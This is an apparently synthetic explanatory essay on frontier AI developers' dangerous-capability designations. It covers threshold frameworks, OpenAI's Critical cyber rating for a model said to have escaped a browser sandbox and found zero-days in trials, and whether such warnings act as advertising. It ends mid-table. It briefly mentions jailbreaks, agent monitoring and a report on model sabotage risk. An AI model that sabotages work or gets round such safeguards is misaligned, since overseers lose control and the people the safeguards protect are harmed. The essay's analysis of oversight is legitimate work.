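# Dangerous-capability designations at AI model launches: caution or advertising?

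## What a dangerous-capability designation is

A dangerous-capability designation is a public statement by an AI developer that one of its models has, or may have, an ability that could cause severe harm and therefore calls for extra safeguards. Most of these abilities concern biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Developers usually make the statement when they launch a model, often in the same documents that describe the model's strengths to customers.

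OpenAI did this on 3 September 2026 with a model called GPT-6 Astra. In the first sentence of OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company called Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". In the second it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability, the higher of the two danger levels in its safety policy. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, with nobody guiding each step. OpenAI greeted the same launch with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.)

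A hospital's head of security could read that announcement about the Critical level as a warning, while an investor could read it as a boast. Critics say that such announcements advertise the model's strength, whether or not anyone intends it. Developers say they are being careful, often before they know that the danger is real. Some overlap is unavoidable because a danger level of this kind describes what a model can do, so a developer who announces that a model has reached one also announces that it is good at something hard. What else readers can learn from a designation depends on how the developer arrived at it.

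### From threshold to launch post

Well before a model exists, its developer sets a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the most explicit of the major policies about what happens next, sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of the three areas it tracks: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while one with Critical capability creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

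Before a launch, OpenAI's staff run automated tests, each with a preset score indicating that the model may have reached a threshold. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could get out of it. If the results leave doubt, they can order slower work such as laboratory studies, attacks by expert testers or evaluation by an outside organisation. All the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. The group considers the test scores but is not bound by them, and makes what OpenAI calls a "holistic judgment". It also judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and sends its recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, who can accept or reject it. A board committee oversees the leadership.

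Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment can go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the risk anyway. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is vaguer, and leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". At all three companies, outsiders may test, advise or comment but have no power to decide.

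A dangerous-capability designation triggers safeguards. Some protect against misuse, for example by blocking dangerous answers, monitoring accounts, and limiting the riskiest functions to vetted users. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which Anthropic first activated for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, includes both kinds. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model rated High, and also during development for one rated Critical.

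The last step is publication, mainly in the system card, where the developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at launch. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) is typical. It gives the biological designation in the introduction but the biological evidence only in the fifth chapter. Before that evidence, it covers tests for prohibited content, invented facts and "jailbreaks" (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), then the danger of malicious web pages hijacking the model. A launch post is shorter still, often reducing the designation to a single word such as "High" or "Critical", which is what most people will see.

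### What the thresholds are

The three frameworks differ more in wording than in purpose. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and defines them by "uplift", a common term in this field for how much a model improves someone's ability to do harm compared with the tools they already have. The table gives the central phrases for biological and cyber risk.

| Framework and level | Biological or chemical risk | Cyber risk |
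|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026), known types of weapon | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make or obtain, and then use, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | No threshold |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, novel weapons | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them | No threshold |
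| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), High | Gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, enabling them "to create known biological or chemical threats" | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" |
| OpenAI, version 2, Critical | Can "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or can carry out the full making of a biological threat with no human help | Can, unaided, "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems, or can plan and execute novel attacks from a high-level goal |
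| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026), Critical Capability Level | Gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", with "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add to expected harm at that scale |

A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and a hardened system is one its owners have reinforced against attack.

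The companies' labels are not equivalent, partly because they use different baselines. OpenAI measures assistance against the tools available in 2021, Google DeepMind against a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic has no cyber threshold, although in 2026 it announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it because of its hacking ability. Almost every definition also depends on a word like "meaningful", "significantly" or "sufficient", so two honest panels could disagree about the same test results. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and the same is surely true of the other companies' assessments.

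All three companies also keep revising their frameworks. Google DeepMind has published four versions since May 2024. The latest adds Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical ones and cover significant but not severe harm. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in mid-August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and that Astra was already close to the Critical threshold. When OpenAI designated Astra two weeks later, it still used the 2025 definition.

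Anthropic has changed the most, and its vocabulary causes confusion. In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, an AI Safety Level (ASL) could mean a class of model or a set of safeguards. From version 2.0, in October 2024, the term covered only safeguards, and Anthropic called the danger levels Capability Thresholds. So in 2025 "ASL-3" strictly meant a set of protections, though it is easily mistaken for a grade for the model. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the plan to attach a fixed list of controls to each future level of ability. Anthropic now asks what argument a developer should be able to make that the risk is low. It keeps the ASL label for protections it already has, and still promises to maintain or improve on ASL-3 protections for models that could help make known chemical or biological weapons.

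Version 3.0 also changed Anthropic's commitment to pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the original policy committed the company to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic declines to follow alone. It argues that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. That may be right, but the change means that Anthropic now commits itself to less than it once did when it announces that a model has passed one of the higher thresholds.

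### Crossing a threshold and failing to rule it out

A developer can give a model a dangerous-capability designation because it has shown that the model crosses a threshold, or because it cannot rule that out. A designation made for the second reason is called precautionary.

The weaker ground is common because of how the tests work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document about the company's legal duties, says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. For example, a model that does badly on a test of laboratory troubleshooting is unlikely to be able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, but one that does well might still fail at a later step that the test leaves out, and nobody is going to run the full experiment to find out. As models improve, they pass the easier tests, and the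 developer can no longer use those tests to rule out danger but still has no proof of it. OpenAI also treats its results as a lower bound on a model's ability, because later tools may draw more out of the model than the testers did.

Each company's policy determines how it treats a model in that middle region. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in 2025, it explained that its rule required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. OpenAI likewise says it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a precautionary designation in May 2025, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT Agent one in July 2025.

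Astra passed through both stages in under a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that after several days of tests it "cannot rule out" that the model had Critical capability. It tightened security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities with the model that did not yet meet the new controls. Its 2025 framework is stricter about a model that has actually reached Critical, and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

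By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious and more recently disclosed vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor on that test too, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. OpenAI now stated that Astra met the threshold. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release in the meantime, and it judged the resulting safeguards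 sufficient for launch.

OpenAI used the label "Critical" both in August, when it could not rule out a dangerous capability, and in September, when it had watched the model use one. People who see only the label will tend to assume the stronger claim, so a precautionary designation can make a model sound more dangerous, and more impressive, than the evidence warrants. Saying "we cannot rule it out" requires so little evidence that the phrase would be convenient for a company that wanted to look powerful, but a company that was simply worried would use it too.

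But doubt does not always lead to a designation. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It still determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Google DeepMind has a separate name for the uncertain state, so outsiders can tell it from a crossing. It sets an "alert threshold" below each Critical Capability Level, and a model that reaches the alert threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan. If the model turns out to be far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may be to move the alert threshold.

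### What the law requires

Developers began these practices voluntarily, and lawmakers then built on them. According to GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act all drew on the companies' frameworks. If the law requires a company to make a statement, that statement is weak evidence that the company wanted to advertise.

OpenAI (2026) published its governance framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. By its account, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires a document on how the company manages catastrophic risk, and "transparency reports" on the models the law covers. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, OpenAI prepares a similar report on each such model and a public summary of its safety framework. The threshold for harm is much lower than in the Preparedness Framework. A single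 incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is enough. But for cyber and biological risk, OpenAI copied its own thresholds into the governance framework nearly word for word, renaming High as Tier 2 and Critical as Tier 3.

A developer in OpenAI's position therefore has to assess these dangers and report on them, whether or not the results make the model look good. But nothing in OpenAI's account of the rules seems to oblige a company to put the word "Critical" in the second sentence of a launch announcement. OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as going beyond current legal requirements in places, and Anthropic deals with SB 53 in documents separate from its scaling policy. SB 53 did not compel the designations of May and July 2025, because it became law only that September. OpenAI could probably have said nothing about Astra until its launch, since it describes its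 reporting duties mainly in terms of deployed models and had not yet released Astra on 7 August. It said it spoke early to be transparent with the public and with people who work on safety and security.

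## How a warning can advertise, and how to tell it from caution

People who call a dangerous-capability designation "marketing" usually mean that readers who hear that a model is dangerous conclude that it is powerful, and that the developer gains when they do. Often they also mean that the developer issues the warning for the sake of that gain. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have meant all three things when he spoke of "fear-based marketing" in connection with Claude Mythos Preview, but each can be true or false without the others. Readers might believe that a model is powerful and for that reason refuse to allow it on their computers. A developer might gain because a warning makes the company look honest, even though nobody thinks any better of the model. Or a company might try to frighten customers into buying, and fail.

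### The advertising reading

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in 2021. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, defines it as criticism that depends on and feeds the hype around the technology it criticizes. One of its examples is emotion AI, software that supposedly detects people's feelings. If campaigners win a ban on some uses of the software by warning how powerfully it could manipulate the public, they also help its makers persuade employers that it can read a job applicant's emotions.

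Vinsel's term, "criti-hype", was for critics. When a developer designates its own model as dangerous, the critic is also the seller, which strengthens the suspicion that the warning is advertising. Vice introduced a podcast episode on criti-hype by saying that these technologies could ruin us all, or at least "that's what people tell you when they're selling something".

The fullest recent statement of the argument that warnings advertise is Serazio (2026), *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, a Fortune article by a professor of communication at Boston College. It responds to Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose resignation post had spread widely the month before. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added: "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio replies that a warning can be both sincere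 and marketing. He argues that because AI is enormously expensive and its business model is still speculative, companies seeking investment need to sell it as the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end history. "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails," he writes. He considers the warnings part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not".

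Serazio asserts that readers infer power and that companies gain, but he leaves motive open. His argument is therefore harder to dismiss than a charge of bad faith, but it needs evidence about buyers and investors, and he offers little. His own research points the other way for the general public. The themes he lists from more than seventy television commercials for AI include entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, with AI organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. When AI companies advertise to the public, they seem to prefer homely uses to frightening ones. If warnings of danger do help sell AI, they probably work on investors, governments and large companies.

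*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) lists several benefits that technology companies get from talk of existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival. Such talk makes their products look sophisticated, encourages investment, and draws attention away from disputes over matters like copyright. It also gives executives influence over regulation, and lets them call for rules on future systems while avoiding rules on the ones they already sell. AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* says the chief executives might have agreed on the strategy in a secret meeting, but that it's more likely they simply saw how powerful the framing was.

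Most of this criticism is about extinction warnings, which are much vaguer than capability designations. Nobody can test whether AI will end civilisation by 2030. A designation names one model and one ability, and the model's developer usually publishes some test results, so outsiders have some chance of finding out whether the designation was true.

### The caution reading

On the caution reading, a developer designates a model because it does not know how dangerous the model is, and because releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is much worse than adding safeguards to a harmless one. Suppose, for illustration, that it is 100 times worse. If the safeguards work, they are then worth having whenever the chance of danger is above 1%. A company that follows this rule will designate many models that later turn out to be harmless, so a false alarm is poor evidence that the company was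 advertising. But this also makes the caution reading hard to refute, because a company can explain away every false alarm the same way.

The usual reply to critics, which Serazio accepts, is that a warning can be sincere, true and profitable at once. A surveyor who finds dry rot may be right and worried about it, and also own the firm that treats it. Some defenders of the warnings go further and reject the commercial explanation outright. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) considers the charge that Elon Musk warned about AI to increase sales, and objects that Musk gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made the charge. The gift does suggest real concern, but a sincere warning can still help sales, and the date of the accusation has little bearing on whether Musk's did.

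A company has to satisfy its staff as well as its customers. In August 2026, after OpenAI slowed work on Astra, Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom called the slowdown a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and argued that more of the company's researchers would leave without a pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which reported the remark, noted that OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior people had recently left. Keeping worried staff benefits the company, but they stay because they believe it is being careful. Their decision has little to do with how strong they think the model is, since they have already seen it.

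The same article makes it hard to believe that commercial pressure pushes every company towards alarm. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safeguards were good enough for it to carry on. Either announcement could please an investor, because a pause suggests a very powerful model and carrying on suggests a product that will arrive on time.

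### How much a designation reveals about strength

How much a dangerous-capability designation should raise a reader's estimate of a model's power depends partly on how often developers designate unexceptional models. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks a new model has a 30% chance of leading the field, and that developers designate 80% of leading models and 20% of the rest. Out of 100 such models, developers would designate 24 of the 30 that lead and 14 of the 70 that do not. Since 24 of the 38 designated models lead, a reader who learns of a designation should raise the estimate from 30% to 63%.

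If developers become more cautious and also designate 60% of the weaker models, they will designate 42 of those 70 models along with the same 24 of the 30 leaders. Only 24 of the 66 designated models will then be leaders, so a designation should raise the reader's estimate that a model is a leader to no more than 36%.

| Developers' practice (illustrative) | Leading models designated | Other models designated | Chance that a designated model leads | Chance that an undesignated model leads |
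|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 80% | 20% | 63% | 10% |
| Precautionary | 80% | 60% | 36% | 18% |

The important figure is the ratio between the two rates of designation, which is 4 to 1 under the selective practice and only 4 to 3 under the precautionary one. If models keep improving while a threshold stays fixed, every serious developer's model will eventually cross it. The ratio will then be 1 to 1, and a designation will no longer be evidence of who is ahead.

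A precautionary designation can mislead readers who assume that developers follow the selective practice. With the same numbers, those readers will put the chance at 63% when it is really 36%. The advertising value of a cautious designation comes almost entirely from that error, and a developer can remove much of that value by stating prominently that it has not shown that the model is dangerous. The share of readers who make the error would have to be measured, and it surely differs between security engineers who read system cards and investors who read headlines.

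The example also assumes that the reader knows nothing else about the model. At an ordinary launch, the developer publishes benchmark scores on the same day, customers can try the model within hours, and the designation adds little to what they find. If the developer withholds the model, outsiders may have little other information about it.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when the speaker can make it without expense and nothing compels them to be truthful. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the classic model in 1982, in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not and chooses what to tell them. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a study of how AI systems express uncertainty, summarises the result: the further the sender's aims diverge from the receiver's, the less information gets through, until the messages become "uninformative babbling".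 An investor wants to know how good a model is, while its developer wants the investor to think it is very good. Their aims differ considerably, so the investor should give little weight to the bare sentence "we cannot rule out that this model is dangerous".

Economists later developed variants of the economic model that are closer to real designations. In one, lying hurts the sender. In another, from Sobel in 1985, the two sides meet repeatedly, and the sender may be more honest to build credibility. Both apply to some extent here. A developer that designates an AI model has to put the promised safeguards in place or break its own published policy. It will also launch another model in a few months, probably to many of the same readers. But in a third variant, the sender's wish to seem well informed interferes with honest communication. A safety team might prefer to say confidently that a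 model is or isn't dangerous rather than admit that its tests can't settle the matter.

A costly signal works differently. In 1973 Michael Spence explained how a university degree could tell employers something about an applicant even if the course taught nothing useful, provided that able students find a degree easier to get than others do. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and entrepreneurship, describes a signal as credible when some senders can supply the knowledge and effort behind it more easily than others. If the expense is the same for everyone, sending the signal shows only that the sender thought the result worth the money.

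*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) applies signalling theory to how AI developers try to show that their work benefits society. Two examples from biology also fit AI warnings fairly well. A gazelle that sees a predator may leap high, which a slow gazelle cannot fake. Poisonous frogs have bright colours that warn predators off, but Rosenstock notes that harmless frogs can have the same colours and be protected too. A designation that rests on "we cannot rule it out" is like the frog's colouring, because a developer with a mediocre model could issue it too. A previously unknown flaw in a major browser is more like the leap, because the browser's makers can confirm and repair it.

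Rosenstock also warns against assuming that a signal means whatever the sender intended. Every visible act by a company can influence what outsiders believe, and the same act can mean different things to staff, competitors, consumers and regulators. If people treat all signals as deliberate, questioning a misleading one becomes an accusation of bad faith, as it has in much of the public argument over designations.

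### The case of the delayed chatbot

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought these ideas to AI policy in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. The report defines costly signals as statements or actions that will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if the sender backs down or fails to follow through. This definition is narrower than Spence's because it concerns promises and threats. CSET distinguishes four types of costly signal, and the last column of the table suggests what each might look like at a model launch.

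| Mechanism | When the sender pays | CSET's example | Possible counterpart at a launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | On breaking a public commitment | Public commitments to test AI models | A published threshold and a promise to act on it |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | Security work completed before release |
| Installment costs | In the future | Sustained verification of AI systems | Monitoring users and turning some away for as long as the model is on sale |
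| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance of recovering the money later | Investment in more interpretable models | Safety research that also improves the product |

CSET's case study of private companies compared two attempts to signal responsibility. One was the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023, which set out the model's risks in detail. Researchers who wanted to understand those risks received it well, but it did less to signal OpenAI's commitment to safety more widely because the company's other actions overshadowed it. Four months earlier, OpenAI had released ChatGPT with no comparable document, presumably because the underlying model was already in wide use. Rivals hurried to catch up, and Google created a "green lane" to speed products through its internal reviews. OpenAI also faced criticism over copyright, the working conditions of its data labellers, and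 how easily users could get round the model's safeguards.

Anthropic, by contrast, held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET classed the lost revenue as an installment cost and concluded that the delay had made Anthropic's commitment to safety more credible, since the company had given up a chance to be first. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the report, sat on OpenAI's board at the time, and Fortune (2024) later noted that she had praised Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.

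The comparison helps explain why forgoing sales can persuade people whom a long document does not. But when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, decided against a release in the summer of 2022, nobody knew how large the market for chatbots would be. The possible cost of the delay became clear only after ChatGPT's success. The story has also been useful to Anthropic since. Futurism, in a sceptical article on the company's weakened pause commitment, accuses Amodei of "mythologizing" the decision and treats it as the best example of a carefully crafted image. Anthropic could have made a real sacrifice in 2022 and still benefited from it for years afterwards. In CSET's terms, part of an installment cost would then have turned out to be reducible.

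Such evidence may also become outdated. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examined how the United States might convince rival governments that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two difficulties they identify also apply to companies. First, a sacrifice distinguishes restrained actors from aggressive ones only if it is larger than what an aggressive actor hopes to gain by pretending. Second, in the standard models an actor's character is fixed, but in reality leaders and their aims change. A few weeks of lost sales may look small beside the gains from a share offering. Anthropic's conduct in 2022, when it was a small company, is limited evidence of what it would do in 2026.

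### What withholding a model can show

Withholding a model does not prove that it is extraordinary, even though withholding seems to be the costliest thing a developer can do with a model. Under Spence's condition, withholding would prove strength only if it cost a developer with a strong model less than one with a weak model, but it costs the developer with the strong model more.

In another example with invented numbers, one developer has a finished model that would earn $100 million a month, and a second has a model it could not sell because it is unreliable or too expensive to run. Both announce that their model is too dangerous to release and hold it back for three months, and the publicity is worth $50 million to each. The first developer gives up $300 million in earnings, so it ends up $250 million worse off. The second gives up nothing and ends up $50 million better off. If both cared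 only about money, only the second would make the announcement. A reader who knew nothing else about a withheld model would therefore have some reason to suspect that it was not ready.

A reader who already believes that the model would sell sees a company giving up a net $250 million, and can conclude that the company had some other reason worth at least that much to it. Preventing harm is an obvious candidate. Withholding the model can therefore be strong evidence of caution, but only to people who already believe it would sell. Creating that belief takes other evidence, such as tests by outsiders or flaws that the model found and software makers have confirmed.

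The size of the loss from withholding a model varies. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that laboratories depend on the few months after a release when a model is still at the frontier, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. On that view, withholding is very expensive because every week of delay uses up part of those months. It is much cheaper if the company lacks the computing power to serve many customers anyway, or if it sells the model privately to a few large ones while the public waits. The publicity might also be worth more than $50 million to a company about to raise tens of billions.

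Restricted access can be a sensible precaution. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) used a game to study when a laboratory should release a model that can both find and exploit software flaws. A defender has to detect a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit, so giving both sides the model at once leaves the attacker's advantage in place. Withholding it from both does not help either, because the defender is then stuck with the older model too. The best policy in the game is to give the defender the model first and release it more widely later, balancing the length of the wait against the money lost.

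The result assumes that the laboratory in the model counts the defender's welfare as part of its own payoff, so it illustrates what a developer that cared about cyber risk would do. Such a developer would choose early users for their ability to fix vulnerabilities, and would have a reason for when it opened access to others. An indefinite embargo would be harder to explain as protection for defenders, unless nobody had yet worked out how to prevent misuse.

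### Experiments on warnings

An experiment could settle whether people think more highly of an AI model when its developer calls it dangerous. Researchers could show two groups the same launch post, with a "High" or "Critical" designation in only one version, and ask each group how capable the model seems and how much they would pay for it. Nobody appears to have published such a test. The closest studies are about other kinds of warnings or products.

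Warnings about an AI system's faults make people trust it less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 2,610 participants. Each discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Some saw no label, some saw a banner stating that they were talking to an AI, and others saw a banner warning of flattery, with or without a description of its effects. The plain AI banner made no significant difference. Both flattery warnings lowered trust in the system's performance by 0.11 standard deviations and its perceived moral trustworthiness by 0.16 to 0.18. They also made people slightly less likely to say they would return. These effects are small, and the warnings did little to reduce the chatbot's influence on what people decided.

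*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) also found, in a controlled experiment on health information, that telling people about the risks of language models reduced their trust in them, especially when the risks were relevant to the task. It made people favor the models less for answering medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

Neither result is strong evidence against the advertising reading, because a label about flattery or mistakes warns that the product is worse than it looks, whereas a dangerous-capability designation warns that it is alarmingly good at something. A more relevant study, summarised by the American Marketing Association, included four experiments in which researchers presented AI to consumers as better than humans. This framing could set off existential worries. People who were already anxious about AI reacted worst, which could lower their trust in the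 brand and make them more willing to boycott it. If that carries over to designations, readers may well take a warning of danger as a sign that the model is powerful, and like the company less for it. However, the experiments tested claims of superiority rather than danger, and consumers don't sign the largest contracts.

Political scientists at the University of Zurich tested the effect of catastrophic news on a much larger scale, in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They compared headlines about AI catastrophes with headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports that the catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe but did not reduce concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. This is evidence against the charge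 that companies can use talk of catastrophe to distract ordinary readers from problems like bias. It leaves open whether they can distract legislators, who have limited time and may hear from chief executives in person.

Fear of catastrophe also seems to motivate little action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, in every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children worked best. A company that talks about catastrophe may therefore sound formidable to investors without provoking much of a campaign against it.

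The best evidence that a warning can increase sales comes from ordinary consumer goods. *Warnings of Adverse Side Effects Can Backfire Over Time* (Steinhart, Carmon and Trope, 2013) reports four studies of advertisements that mentioned a product's side effects. In some of them, participants could buy cigarettes or artificial sweeteners after seeing an advertisement. The researchers found that warnings could make a product more appealing when time passed between seeing the advertisement and either making the decision or using the product. *Scary Health Warnings Can Boost Sales* (Carmon, Steinhart and Trope, 2013) explains that a warning makes the seller seem honest, and that over time people remember this impression better than the content of the warning. One of the experiments had 71 smokers, a small sample for a general rule.

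If the same thing happens with AI, a designation could help sales by making customers trust the developer more, even if no one infers that the model is powerful. The delay also fits AI sales, since a company that reads about a model in September may not sign a contract until November. Carmon has suggested that warnings about an investment could backfire in the same way. But smokers bear the risk of smoking themselves, while an AI-assisted attack would mainly harm people other than the buyer, so buyers may not treat the two kinds of warning alike.

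Surveys of the public cannot settle the matter either. Serazio, citing a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026, calls AI a "deeply unpopular" technology. If years of warnings were meant to make the public fond of AI, they have not worked. But a person can dislike AI and still think it powerful, and may even dislike it for that reason. A developer looking for investors or selling to banks also needs other things more than the public's affection. The case that warnings are advertising is therefore weak for the public and largely untested for investors and business customers, the audiences that matter most to it.

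### Telling the two readings apart

There is so little direct evidence about readers that telling caution from advertising depends mostly on looking at what developers do. Five kinds of observation help.

| Observation | Favours the advertising reading | Favours the caution reading |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The warning arrives when the company wants money or attention | The warning follows the test results, even at an awkward moment |
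| Cost borne | Sales go on as before, or there was nothing ready to sell | The company loses revenue, removes functions or turns customers away |
| Outside verification | Readers have only the company's account | Independent testers can check the claim and publish what they find |
| Prominence in sales material | The company presents the danger as a measure of ability | The danger appears mainly in technical documents, with advice for those at risk |
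| Avoided designations | The company designates when it is cheap and impressive, and avoids it when it is expensive | The company applies the same standard whatever the consequences |

The timing of a warning is the easiest sign to observe, but also the easiest to misread. Companies' own policies require a decision before release, so designations will cluster around launches whatever the motive. Similarly, if a company is always raising money, any warning it issues will come shortly before it raises more. Issuing a warning without waiting for a launch is more revealing, as is announcing later that a model was less dangerous than the developer had feared. A cautious developer has a reason to publish such a correction, because it helps others set their own safeguards, while a developer that used the warning as advertising would prefer not to correct it.

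As in the example of the two developers, cost has to be measured carefully. It is how much less the company earned than it otherwise could have, and outsiders seldom know that figure. They can sometimes see smaller drawbacks, such as customers complaining that safeguards block legitimate work.

Outside verification is the best way to find out whether a model can do what its developer claims, but it is weaker evidence of the developer's motive. A company with a powerful model would welcome outside confirmation whether it was worried about the model or boasting about it. Verification is clearer evidence of caution when the testers also examine the safeguards and are free to report any weaknesses.

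A prominent designation in a launch post is not suspicious in itself, because users need to know about restrictions that affect them. One test is whether the passage tells them anything they could act on. It would be more suspicious if a company's sales staff quoted the designation to customers as a reason to buy. Internal messages describing it as a selling point would be almost the only direct evidence of intent, and without them a claim about motive will usually remain a guess. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* makes the general point that "not all signals are intentional".

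Avoided designations are the hardest to notice, because a company seldom announces that it has decided against a warning, but they may be the most informative. Anthropic had doubts about Claude Opus 4.6 and AI research that could have plausibly justified a designation, yet it did not issue one. This counts against the advertising reading, because developers who saw designations simply as good publicity would welcome every plausible excuse for one, and few claims would excite investors more than a model that can do AI research by itself. It also counts somewhat against the caution reading, because a company that gave doubt the same weight everywhere might have designated the model. A third possibility is that developers find designations burdensome and issue them when the evidence or their own rules leave them little choice.

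## GPT-2 and the staged release of 2019

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It warned that people might misuse the model, for example to produce fake news and spam, and held most of it back for that reason. No company policy required the warning. OpenAI had not yet written down any capability thresholds, and the harms it worried about were far milder than the mass deaths its later framework covers. Researchers have argued ever since about whether OpenAI was being cautious or seeking publicity.

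### What OpenAI held back

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given a few opening lines, it could continue for several paragraphs. In the best-known sample, it turned two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes into a news story featuring a biologist called Jorge Pérez from the University of La Paz. OpenAI admitted in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that only about half of its samples were reasonable even on familiar topics like Brexit.

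AI researchers at the time normally published a paper, the code and the trained model together. OpenAI published a paper, the smallest of four versions of GPT-2, and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI said it could imagine people using such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment, wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and promised to discuss the strategy again in six months.

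OpenAI did not announce a schedule for the larger versions. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI revised its position in May to what it called a "staged release", in which it would publish larger versions one at a time and study how people used each.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI published alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
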